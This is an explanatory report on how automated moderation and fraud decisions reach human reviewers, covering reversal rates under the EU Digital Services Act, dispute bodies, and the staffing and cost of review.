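# Human Review of Automated Decisions at Scale: Costs, Backlogs and the People Who Do the Work

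## How an automated decision reaches a human reviewer

In human review, a person with the power to change the outcome examines a case. Social media platforms and banks use it to supplement software that makes most decisions alone. The software takes down a video or blocks a payment, and a person examines the case only if something triggers a review. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union for breaking its rules, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

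Engineers and lawyers often speak of a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must take part in an automated decision or can intervene in it. The phrase covers both a moderator who must approve every removal and one who hears of a removal only when the user complains. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on content moderation, found that definitions differ considerably between disciplines and identified 14 factors that influence whether the person's involvement is meaningful.

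### A removed post

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing under a state disclosure law, describes how an uploaded video reaches a human moderator. Before the video appears, automated systems check its images, audio, title and description. If they find nothing, the video goes live. If they find a possible violation with high confidence, they remove the video at once, which TikTok allows where violations are most clear-cut, as with nudity. If the confidence is lower, the video goes to a moderator, who posts or removes it.

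"Confidence" here is a score, a classifier's estimate of how likely the post is to break a given rule. (A classifier is a model trained on past examples.) The score alone does not affect the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers.

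That separate system commonly works with two thresholds. It accepts everything that scores below the lower threshold, rejects everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to people. With thresholds at 0.20 and 0.95, a post that scores 0.10 stays up, a post at 0.97 comes down, and a post at 0.60 goes to a reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this arrangement in general form. A wider band between the thresholds lets reviewers catch more of the machine's mistakes but takes more staff time. In the paper's simulations, the gain shrinks as the band widens, until extra review corrects very little.

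The middle band goes to reviewers because a person is most likely to disagree with the machine there. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that this reasoning assumes all types of post are equally unpredictable. If one type looks harmless on average but varies widely, reviewing it may do more good than reviewing borderline posts that mostly turn out alike. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the queue, so the same settings send reviewers too many posts on a busy day and too few on a quiet one.

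A video that passes the first check can still be reviewed later. Users may report it, or TikTok's systems may send it to moderators simply because it has drawn many views. However, not all user reports reach a human reviewer. Meta (2024) acknowledges that its technology settles some without one.

After TikTok removes the video, it notifies the user in the app and gives the reason. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the bloc's law on online platforms, requires this notice. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* calls it a "statement of reasons", and it must cite the law or the term of service behind the decision. The user can then appeal, which means asking the platform to reconsider its decision. Platforms' legal reports call this an internal complaint. TikTok sends appeals to content moderators, who decide whether to restore the video.

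A user in the EU who loses an appeal to the platform can turn to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation certified under the Digital Services Act. The body asks the platform for the content, judges whether the platform applied its own rules properly, and tells both sides its decision, which does not bind the platform. Few cases get this far. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, while users have appealed 165 million decisions to platforms since the law began to apply.

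### A frozen account

Banks start in much the same way, with a model that gives each payment a score, typically the probability of fraud from 0 to 1. Rules then combine the score with facts about the payment, such as its size, to determine one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, notes that a single payment can trigger contradictory rules, so each rule needs a priority.

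Banks call a flagged case an alert, and *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes how they handle one. The bank first contacts the customer, usually through a mobile app or a message, which resolves most alerts. If the customer does not respond, or the transaction does not qualify for the automated path, a fraud specialist searches internal and external records and may contact the account owner. When the specialists run out of time, the bank drops the remaining alerts or sometimes puts them in a backlog.

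Dropping an alert lets a possibly fraudulent payment stand. If the bank freezes an account first and investigates later, the lack of a reviewer hurts the customer instead. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that this happened at Bank of America during the pandemic, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Bank of America issued prepaid cards on which several states paid unemployment benefits. When a cardholder reported a transfer they had not made, the law required the bank to investigate. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank lists what an investigation could include until late September 2020: comparing the transaction's location with the customer's home or habits, looking at cash-machine footage, and contacting the customer. After claims surged, the bank began running them through an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators on 28 September.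 If a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically rejected it and, for most of the following months, also froze the account. The filter had no intermediate category for uncertain claims. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying real fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

The later steps failed too. In California the rejection letters did not mention the freeze. From December the bank sent a second letter about it, but this came several days late, and some customers never got one. People spent hours a day on the phone with the bank and its vendors' agents. To regain access, they generally had to verify their identity with the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its incoming calls. Until March 2021 the bank made an exception only for hardship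 complaints that reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. The regulator, the outside body in this case, issued its order in July 2022, nearly two years after the filter went live.

Having an employee review a flag before an account is frozen does not by itself prevent this. At Wells Fargo, an automated system picked out suspect deposit accounts for employees to review. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank found that from 2011 to 2016 it typically responded to a deposit it believed fraudulent by freezing all of the customer's accounts, when it could have held only that deposit. More than a million customers lost access to their money, on average for at least two weeks. Wells Fargo, too, neither admitted nor denied the findings. Both examples come from enforcement cases, so they show how the process fails but give little information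 about a fraud team's ordinary work. Platforms publish far more about their routine work than banks do.

### Counting the mistakes

A few terms are common in measurements of these systems. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 50 break the rules and a classifier removes 40.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 36 | 4 (false positives) | 40 |
| Left up | 14 (false negatives) | 946 | 960 |
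| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a harmless item that the system treats as a violation, or an honest customer it treats as a fraudster. A false negative is a violation that the system misses. Prevalence is the share of all items that really are violations, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct, here 36 of 40, or 90%.

Suppose ten of the 40 users appeal, and three of them had posted something harmless. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they restore three posts, and the reversal rate (the share of decided appeals in which the original decision is changed wholly or partly) is 30%. This rate is easy to mistake for the error rate, the share of removals that were wrong, which is only 10%. The two rates differ because people with a good case were more likely to appeal. One wrongly removed post stays down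 because its user didn't appeal.

A realistic figure for precision, the share of removals that are correct, is about 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was an error. For the same quarter, Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That sounds much better, but people posted hundreds of billions of items, so it could still mean a hundred million mistakes or more.

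Many false positives closely resemble real violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, found that 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were merely offensive, meaning they were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group. A person with enough time to read the tweet can usually tell the difference.

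### Competing claims on reviewers' time

Reviewers see flagged cases before a decision and appeals afterward. The company controls the number of flagged cases by adjusting its thresholds, but the number of appeals depends on how many people it has restricted and how many of them object. Appeals against removals can reveal only false positives, not violations that stayed up.

The flows of flagged cases and appeals affect each other. A platform short of reviewers can lower its upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, so that the software removes posts that would otherwise have waited for a person. This shortens the queue of flagged cases, but some of the extra removals are wrong, and some of those return as appeals after the user has already been without the post for a while.

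Reviewers cannot check everything, so Meta ranks content for human review by its potential for harm, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules. This makes sense for dangerous posts, but none of these criteria measures how much a wrongful removal hurts the person who posted.

Reviewers also have to check samples of decisions that nobody has disputed. Software selects the flagged cases and dissatisfied users select the appeals, so neither group is representative enough to measure accuracy. To estimate precision, a company can have people re-judge a random sample of removals. To estimate prevalence, it must sample from all content, including posts the software left up. The DSA makes some of this work unavoidable in the EU by requiring platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation.

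Random sampling takes a lot of reviewer time when violations are rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about 15 violations, and chance alone can move the count by eight or so in either direction. Reviewers would check nearly 10,000 harmless items to get an imprecise estimate. The estimate also depends on how reviewers label the samples. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected labelling. Social Media Today quoted TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". The reliability of that figure similarly depends on who checked the decisions and which ones they checked.

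Reviewers' verdicts also serve as training data for the classifier. Lykouris and Weng point out that the classifier learns only from posts it has sent to reviewers, so if it wrongly rates some type of post as harmless, no reviewer sees that type and the error persists. They propose prioritizing posts whose labels would most improve the classifier, but only one at a time, so that enough capacity remains to review other posts.

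### Reviewers and their hours

Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram. Platforms employ some moderators directly and hire others through outsourcing firms. TikTok's US terms of service, for example, mention affiliates, service providers and business partners who may use human moderation. At banks, the reviewers are fraud specialists and, for suspected money laundering, compliance analysts. Vendors' staff may answer the phone, but agents who can only pass on information are not reviewers in the sense used here.

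*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* calculates moderators' capacity by multiplying their number by the posts each one reviews per hour and the hours worked. A hundred moderators who each review one post a minute for seven hours get through 42,000 posts a day. On a platform with ten million daily posts, that is 0.42%, and less if more than one person must review each post. If the number of posts doubles, the company needs another hundred moderators to review the same share, while the software needs only more computing power.

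Real ratios of posts to reviewers are higher. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer. To review them all, each person working 160 hours a month would have to judge about seven posts every second.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a comparable problem in finance. In a hypothetical scenario, conventional rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day, while a machine-learning model raises about 255, which would occupy 12 to 14 analysts. Reviewing all the rule-based alerts at the same pace would take about 27,000 analysts. The model makes review feasible by selecting only the cases most likely to be laundering, which the paper acknowledges is different from finding most of the laundering.

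TikTok and Meta are also bringing in language models to do some of the reviewing. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Any staffing plan depends on a fairly steady flow of errors, but software errors can rise suddenly. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms, an increase too fast for any company to match by recruiting and training reviewers.

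## How many decisions are appealed and how many are reversed

According to the European Commission, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, so a company that hears an appeal is usually interpreting rules it wrote itself.

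### Appeals to the platform

Figures from July 2025 onward are easier to compare than older ones because services now report them in a common machine-readable template, described in the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Before that, each service chose its own file formats, labels and categories. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the appeal tables that the largest services filed for July to December 2025. These services disclosed the outcome of 45.3 million appeals and wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the decisions, or 39.1%. Maynard's totals predate the next reports, which most of these services published in August 2026, according to the European Commission's list.

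The 39.1% is well above the Commission's 30%, but that doesn't necessarily mean platforms are making more mistakes. Maynard's percentage leaves out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints in those six months and published no outcomes. If Google reversed none of the decisions behind those complaints, the rate across all 63.1 million complaints would be 28%, and if it reversed all of them, the rate would be 56%. The Commission did not say in its announcement how it calculated its 30%, but counting undisclosed outcomes as unreversed would give a figure close to that.

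The share of decisions that users appeal is harder to establish, because platforms report their decisions twice and the two counts often disagree. Each platform publishes totals in its transparency report and sends a record of every decision to the Commission's public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two counts for the eight largest social media platforms. They covered decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own terms, which are the vast majority. Facebook's counts were close, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database. TikTok had 259 million in the report and 169 million in the database. Snapchat reported 19.8 million decisions but sent the database records of only 0.7 million.

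The table below lists the report totals that Trujillo and colleagues collected alongside Maynard's appeal counts. The last column gives the platforms' own figures for precision.

| July to December 2025 | Decisions | Appeals | Appeals per 100 decisions | Reversal rate | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46.2% | 97.6% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 6.7 | 36% | 96% and 97% |
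| YouTube, including advertisements | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 9.6% | 86% (advertisements 96%) |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 11.8% | 94% |

The appeal ratios are rough. Users have six months to appeal, so a complaint from July may concern a removal from the spring, and some complainants object to a post that the platform left up. The ratios also depend on which count is used. With the database totals, TikTok's ratio rises from 6 to 9 per 100, and Snapchat's from less than 1 to 19. By either count, users appeal fewer than one in ten decisions on TikTok, and the same is true of Facebook and Instagram combined, although Instagram's own ratio is higher, at roughly 12 or more per 100.

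### Why services differ so much

Online shops reverse a far larger share of the decisions that users appeal than social media platforms do. SHEIN reversed 93.5%, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%, while TikTok, Facebook and Instagram each reversed between 30% and 46%.

Differences in accuracy do not explain this spread. YouTube reported the lowest precision of the eight social media platforms but had the lowest reversal rate in the table. TikTok reported that nearly 98% of its automated decisions were right, but it reversed almost half of those that users appealed. If the reversal rate measured how often a service errs, YouTube's would be higher than TikTok's.

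One possible reason is that different people appeal. The DSA allows a platform to temporarily stop handling complaints from a user who keeps filing manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard found that the large services imposed 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1,516,915. The services also suspended people 438 times for filing unfounded reports about other users' content and 827,144 times for repeatedly posting manifestly illegal material.

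If each YouTube suspension followed at least two appeals in the same half-year, the suspended users filed more than three million of the seven million appeals YouTube received. The reversal rate for the remaining appeals would then be about 17%, still far below TikTok's. YouTube's reviewers may also be stricter than TikTok's. Because YouTube decides both whether an appeal succeeds and whether it was worth making, the suspension count is weak evidence that the suspended users' appeals had no merit.

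Maynard suggests that the shops take down many products and restore them on a second look. A seller may also correct the listing or send a missing document, in which case the original takedown may have been right. The totals count both kinds of reversal together. The shops affect the overall reversal rate because Google Shopping had about a third as many appeals as YouTube but reversed three times as many decisions, about 2.0 million against 0.7 million.

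The number of reversals also depends on how much a user can tell the reviewer. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeal tool makes it hard for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence. Meta denies any breach and points to changes it has made to its EU appeal tools, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A reviewer who sees only the post will miss some wrongful removals that a sentence of context would have revealed. But the reversals that reviewer does make are more likely to correct plain mistakes, since nothing about the case has changed since the first decision.

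The method of calculating approval rates also varies. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025, rejected 3,935 and set aside 865 as duplicates. It includes all three groups when calculating its approval rate of 42%, which is almost the same as the 43% it reported for the previous half-year. Without duplicates, the rate fell from 52% to 47%. The earlier period had more duplicates, which hid the drop.

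### Disputes outside the platform

Few users take a dispute further, to an out-of-court dispute body. In the second half of 2025, the large services recorded 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 appeals they decided themselves. Still, DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, which compared five of these bodies, found that together they had reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions from all 27 member states.

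Platforms lost 6,641 of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year, or 85.5%. Many of these rulings are defaults, which a dispute body can issue without having seen the post. Defaults probably account for more of the figure than either explanation Maynard raises, that stronger cases reach this stage or that platforms are too lenient with themselves on the first appeal. Maynard concludes that the data cannot settle the matter.

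Appeals Centre Europe, a large dispute body, hears disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. If a platform has not sent the content within 30 days of being asked, the Centre may rule for the user by default. The Centre's *Transparency Report* can be used to separate these default rulings from its other rulings.

From April 2025 to March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions, and 7,378 of these were defaults, which the platform lost because it did not send the content. The Centre examined the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. Including defaults, platforms lost 88% of the time, which is close to the 85.5% in their own reports. If other dispute bodies have a similar caseload, platforms lost most of the disputes in those reports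 by default.

The 59% is itself an average over very different kinds of dispute:

| What the user wanted | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Default rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own content restored | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Someone else's content removed | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspended account restored | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

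More than 70% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content were about posts that a platform had left up. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought over a thousand of these cases and won 68% of them. People whose own posts were removed won 52% of their cases. The rate varied by rule. For example, the Centre disagreed with 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and services and 48% of removals for nudity.

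We can learn very little from the 35% for suspended accounts. Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 fell within its remit. For each of these, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms have replied that they cannot find the post, or have sent the text of the user's profile instead. Some have argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the procedure altogether. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The few cases the Centre did examine may well be ones where the post was easy to find and clearly broke the rules. If so, the 35% would understate the error rate among the rest.

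A default ruling favours the user, but nobody has checked whether the suspension was justified, and the platform does not have to follow the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users who feel let down by the process.

Platforms may not carry out a decision that a user wins after a full examination either. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The Centre ruled for the photographer because the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But the Centre has sent platforms more than a thousand decisions on cases from the three civil society organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. It took 65 days on average to issue a decision, which is usually too late to matter for a post about current events.

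### What a reversal rate can show

Since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, a reversal rate of 46% does not mean that 46% of all removals were wrong. But a seller or full-time video maker may appeal even a correct removal when money is at stake. A platform cannot correct for these effects without knowing how people who appealed differ from those who didn't.

The number of reversals is more useful than the reversal rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose treating it as a minimum for the number of wrong removals, because each successful appeal is a removal that the platform has conceded was wrong. In the earlier hypothetical example, a classifier removed 40 posts, four of them wrongly, and three of the four users won an appeal. Three reversals in 40 removals imply an error rate of at least 7.5%, and the actual rate was 10%.

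The three authors, who all work at Meta, give a larger example. A platform removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal, so at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If the platform had promised in advance that no more than 3% would be wrong, it can tell from these two numbers that it missed its target, without checking a sample.

The number of reversals is a minimum for the number of errors, even though the people who appealed are unrepresentative. If half of the wronged users don't appeal, the minimum is just further below the true number. The count is also a minimum while appeals are still coming in. A platform on course for 47,000 reversals passes the 3% limit after about 64% of them, and one on course for 150,000 passes it after 20%.

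The argument does need several assumptions:

- Every reversal must belong to the group of removals being measured. A platform cannot divide the reversals it made in March by the removals it made in March, because some of those reversals concern posts it removed in February.
- Each reversal must concern a different removal, so that nobody counts the same post twice.
- The second reviewer must have applied the same rules, with the same strictness, to the same evidence. A post that the platform restored because the user supplied new information does not count, and neither does one it restored out of goodwill.
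- The second reviewer must have been right to reverse the decision.

Agarwal and colleagues relax the last two by allowing some share of the reversals, which they call ε, to be something other than corrected mistakes. If R is the number of reversals and F the number of wrong removals, then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

A platform can test how robust a conclusion is by calculating the value of ε at which the conclusion would fail. With D removals and a permitted error rate b, that value is 1 − bD/R. In the example it is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%, so more than a third of the granted appeals would have to be mistaken or irrelevant before the platform could claim to have met its 3% target. A reader can judge whether that is plausible without knowing who appeals.

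The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on real records. Published figures show how easily the method can mislead. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025, or 2.8% of the 258.7 million it reported. Its stated precision of 97.6% implies an error rate of 2.4%, so TikTok seems to have reversed more decisions than that rate would account for.

However, this contradiction disappears if just 13% of the reversals should be excluded from the calculation, which could easily be the case. Some will concern removals from before July, or posts that TikTok left up after someone reported them. Others will concern decisions by human moderators, which a precision figure for automated systems does not cover. Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most common cause of such a result and recommend ruling them out first. They also insist on checking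 one policy area, country, language and type of removal at a time, whereas TikTok's totals combine them all.

The DSA does not give outsiders what they need to check a platform's accuracy properly against its reversals on appeal. It requires platforms to publish the accuracy they achieved but not to commit to a target beforehand, so outsiders have no target to compare the reversals with. It also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform may calculate it as the share of decisions that were not overturned on appeal. That figure comes from the appeal record, so the record cannot be used to check it, and the platform could raise it by granting fewer appeals.

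A platform can lower its number of reversals by refusing appeals, without correcting a single removal. A low number is therefore not evidence of good moderation. It may mean that the platform made few mistakes, but it may also mean that users didn't know they could appeal or that reviewers rejected valid appeals.

Reports from users can set a similar limit for the violations that a platform misses. Suppose its systems remove one million posts, and it removes another 140,000 only after users report them. Even if all one million removals were correct, the systems found at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, which is too few to meet a 95% target. If the million leaves out posts that a separate system removed for the same type of violation, the calculation makes the platform look worse than it is.

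Neither count covers errors in the removals that nobody appealed, so a platform still needs a random sample to estimate those. Agarwal and colleagues show that it is nearly useless to test moderation by checking whether reversals exceed the highest number of errors consistent with that sample. If moderation gets worse and the sample reflects this, that maximum rises too, and the reversals stay below it. Reversals exceed it mainly when the sample or the records are faulty.

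The people who judge the sample also tend to share a rulebook and training with the people who decide appeals. If both groups misread a rule in the same way, the sample's error rate and the reversal rate on appeal will both be too low. Some evidence from outside the platforms suggests that internal checks and appeals can give different results. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' benefits, randomly picked 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. A study by Ames and colleagues (2019), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, compared the reviewers' findings with what happened when the same cases went to appeal. The extra review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were sent back.

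## What one review costs and who pays for it

The cost of a review starts with the reviewer's time. To estimate it, multiply the hourly cost of employing the reviewer by the handling time (the minutes spent on one case), then divide by the share of paid time that goes into reviewing. The division accounts for breaks, meetings and gaps between cases, which the company also pays for. If w is the hourly cost, t the handling time in minutes and s the productive share, then

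cost per review = (w × t / 60) ÷ s.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer costs $20 an hour, spends three minutes on each case and reviews for 65% of paid time. Three minutes of work cost $1.00, and dividing by 0.65 to account for the remaining paid time gives about $1.54 per case.

TikTok received 15.4 million appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025. If each took three minutes, reviewing them all would take 770,000 hours, or nearly 1.2 million paid hours. A full-time employee is paid for about 1,040 hours in half a year, so TikTok would need about 1,140 reviewers, at a cost of $24 million. If each appeal took ten minutes, it would need about 3,800 reviewers, at a cost of $79 million. That is slightly more people than all the moderators it had for the EU in early 2026.

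### Testing the assumptions

The job site ZipRecruiter estimates that TikTok moderators in the United States earn $15 to $25 an hour, which fits the $20 assumption, though job boards' estimates are rough. Pay is lower elsewhere. *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026) reports salaries of £23,000 to £25,000, or about £12 an hour, based on interviews with eleven TikTok moderators and other safety staff in London, conducted with the support of a trade union. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), moderators in Ghana who work on Meta's platforms through an outsourcing firm earn a base wage of £65 a month, or roughly 40 pence an hour for a full-time job.

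At these wages, the same three-minute review costs about 92 pence in London and 3 pence in Ghana. The gap in what the platforms pay is probably smaller, because an outsourcing firm's price also covers managers, offices and profit.

Three minutes is long for a first review. The London moderators had a target of 172 videos an hour, or 21 seconds each, and mostly watched at double speed. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each if they never pause. At 20 seconds, the formula gives 17 cents per review. But the Indian moderators often picked the items that took the least time, so some harmful posts stayed up and some harmless ones came down.

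*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured cost of $974 for professional reviewers to check 1,500 videos for content that advertisers want to avoid, or 65 cents per video. The reviewers watched at most the first minute of each. The figure is review time multiplied by hourly pay, so it leaves out unproductive time. If 65% of paid time were productive, the cost would be $1.00 per video. The researchers work for Zefr, which classifies videos for advertisers, and they were comparing the reviewers with cheaper software.

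The 65% is harder to check. *Behind TikTok's boom*, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's 2022 investigation, describes a moderator in Colombia who worked from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks. That left at most 78% of his shift for reviewing, before subtracting any meetings or training. In London, TikTok scored moderators on how much of their time they spent on cases, and counselling sessions did not count. On the illustrative figures, one hour of counselling in a 40-hour week would lower the productive share from 65% to 62.5% and raise the cost of a review from $1.54 to $1.60. The six-cent increase is small, but moderators scored this way may still skip counselling because the lost hour would lower their score.

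Training, rechecking, software and management all add to the cost of a review. One London moderator had two weeks of training, mostly on policy. At $20 an hour, that is $1,600, which adds 6 cents to each three-minute review if the moderator stays for a year and 24 cents if they leave after three months. Having a colleague recheck one case in twenty adds another 8 cents.

The language of a case can affect its cost more than any of these factors. A full-time reviewer costs $800 a week and can decide about 520 three-minute cases. If a small language has only 100 cases a week and its reviewer has no other work, each case costs $8. TikTok's London office eventually covered more than 70 language markets, and Gebrekidan reports that the company often hired people who spoke several languages to save money. One moderator recalled that Portuguese colleagues who knew little or none of his language had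 used translation tools to handle videos in it until TikTok hired native speakers.

### Why appeals take longer

A moderator making a first decision can often stop at the first clear violation, but someone deciding an appeal also has to understand why the platform acted and what the user says in reply. In the EU, the platform must then send the user a reasoned decision, which takes time to write unless the reviewer picks a standard text.

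Checking context adds to the time a review takes. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies, gives the example of a reported comment on a video. To judge it, a reviewer needs the rest of the thread, the video, and the video's caption and description. The description alone might show that the video was educational. Reviewing all this could easily take ten minutes, even for a five-word comment.

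The Italian dispute body ADR Center allows up to two hours of professional work for a basic case, more than 300 times as long as the London moderators had for a video. Its *Service Fees* page defines a basic case as one user, one piece of content, one language and a routine application of the rules. Appeals inside a platform presumably take a time between these two, so three and ten minutes are both plausible guesses.

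Financial cases can also be slow to review. The staffing in the Rwandan mobile-money scenario described earlier amounts to roughly 25 minutes of paid time per alert. At $20 an hour, each alert would cost about $8 to review.

### Who gains from a correction

Whether $1.54 is worth spending depends on who is counting. Let c be the cost of a review, p the chance that it reverses the original decision, and B the company's gain from a reversal, such as the profit from a customer who would otherwise have left. A company that cares only about profit will review the case if

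p × B > c.

The user's loss, L, does not appear in this condition because the company does not bear it. If we count the user's loss as well, the review is worthwhile whenever

p × (B + L) > c.

Suppose a platform removes a small seller's video. The seller will lose $20 in profit if the video stays down, the platform will gain $2 from putting it back, and the chance of reversal is 30%.

| | Platform alone | Platform and seller together |
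|---|---|---|
| Gain from a reversal | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| Expected gain at a 30% chance | $0.60 | $6.60 |
| Cost of the review | $1.54 | $1.54 |
| Net result | −$0.94 | +$5.06 |
| Lowest chance of reversal at which a review pays | 77% | 7% |

Reviewing an appeal with a 7% to 77% chance of success is worthwhile for the platform and the seller combined, but not for the platform alone. Ignoring a million appeals like this one would save the platform $940,000 and cost sellers an expected $6 million.

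The calculation should also include losses to other people, such as the victims of a scam that a reviewer mistakenly restores. The example assumes that the review comes in time, but if the seller's video advertised a weekend sale, a reversal on Monday recovers very little of the $20.

B can be larger than $2. At a 30% chance of reversal, the platform would break even if each correction were worth $5.13 to it. A customer who pays a monthly subscription could easily be worth that much, while someone who occasionally looks at advertisements may not be. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), an economic model of a profit-maximising platform, treats advertising and subscription as separate cases.

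Fines also change the result. Suppose that ignoring a million appeals carries a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1 per appeal, which raises the platform's expected gain from reviewing to $1.60, just above the cost. If the regulator rarely investigates, or the platform expects to negotiate a smaller fine, the platform will go back to ignoring appeals.

Reversals also give the company examples of mistakes for retraining its classifier. With the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the company can use them to calculate a minimum count of wrong removals at almost no extra cost. This information is hard to price because its value comes from the whole collection of appeals. The company learns little from the thousandth reversal of the same mistake, though it matters just as much to the person whose post was removed.

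Dispute bodies' rulings can serve the same purpose, according to a DSA Observatory article, which suggests that platforms use them to adjust thresholds and retrain moderators. It was written by employees of User Rights, a German dispute body funded by fees from platforms, and Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. They have an interest in this argument, although it is a reasonable one.

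### When a limit is justified

Some appeals are not worth reviewing even when we count the user's loss. In the seller example, an appeal with a 2% chance of success has an expected benefit of 44 cents and costs $1.54 to review. Reviewing a thousand of them would take 77 paid hours, nearly a week's work for two reviewers, and people with better cases would have to wait.

Weak appeals are hard to identify before someone has read them. The law lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded complaints, but only after reviewers have spent time on several. *AppealMod* (2023) instead deliberately makes the appeal process more demanding to reduce moderators' workload. A longer form can deter a spammer who files hundreds of appeals, but it can also deter someone with one good case who struggles with the language of the form. A company that adds such a step should therefore check whether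 the number of successful appeals falls along with the total, which would mean the form is turning away people who were right.

A small charge has the same weakness. Appeals Centre Europe once listed a five-euro user fee to prevent abuse, refundable to users who won, but now hears disputes for free. Five euros is little for a business but might be more than a teenager would pay to recover a video.

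The extent of abuse is disputed. In its 2024 *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies*, the technology industry association CCIA asked for safeguards against abuse. Two years later, the ODS Network said that the disputes its members had received showed no worrying pattern, and that filing many complaints is not in itself abuse. Neither group is neutral, because CCIA's members pay the fees that the ODS Network's members earn from disputes.

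### Keeping appeals down

A company can also save money by making it difficult to appeal. The ODS Network describes a platform that tells users about dispute bodies only in a banner, which they have to open through a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". The banner then links to the European Commission's list of those bodies. Another platform, after temporarily suspending an account, tells the user only about its own customer support.

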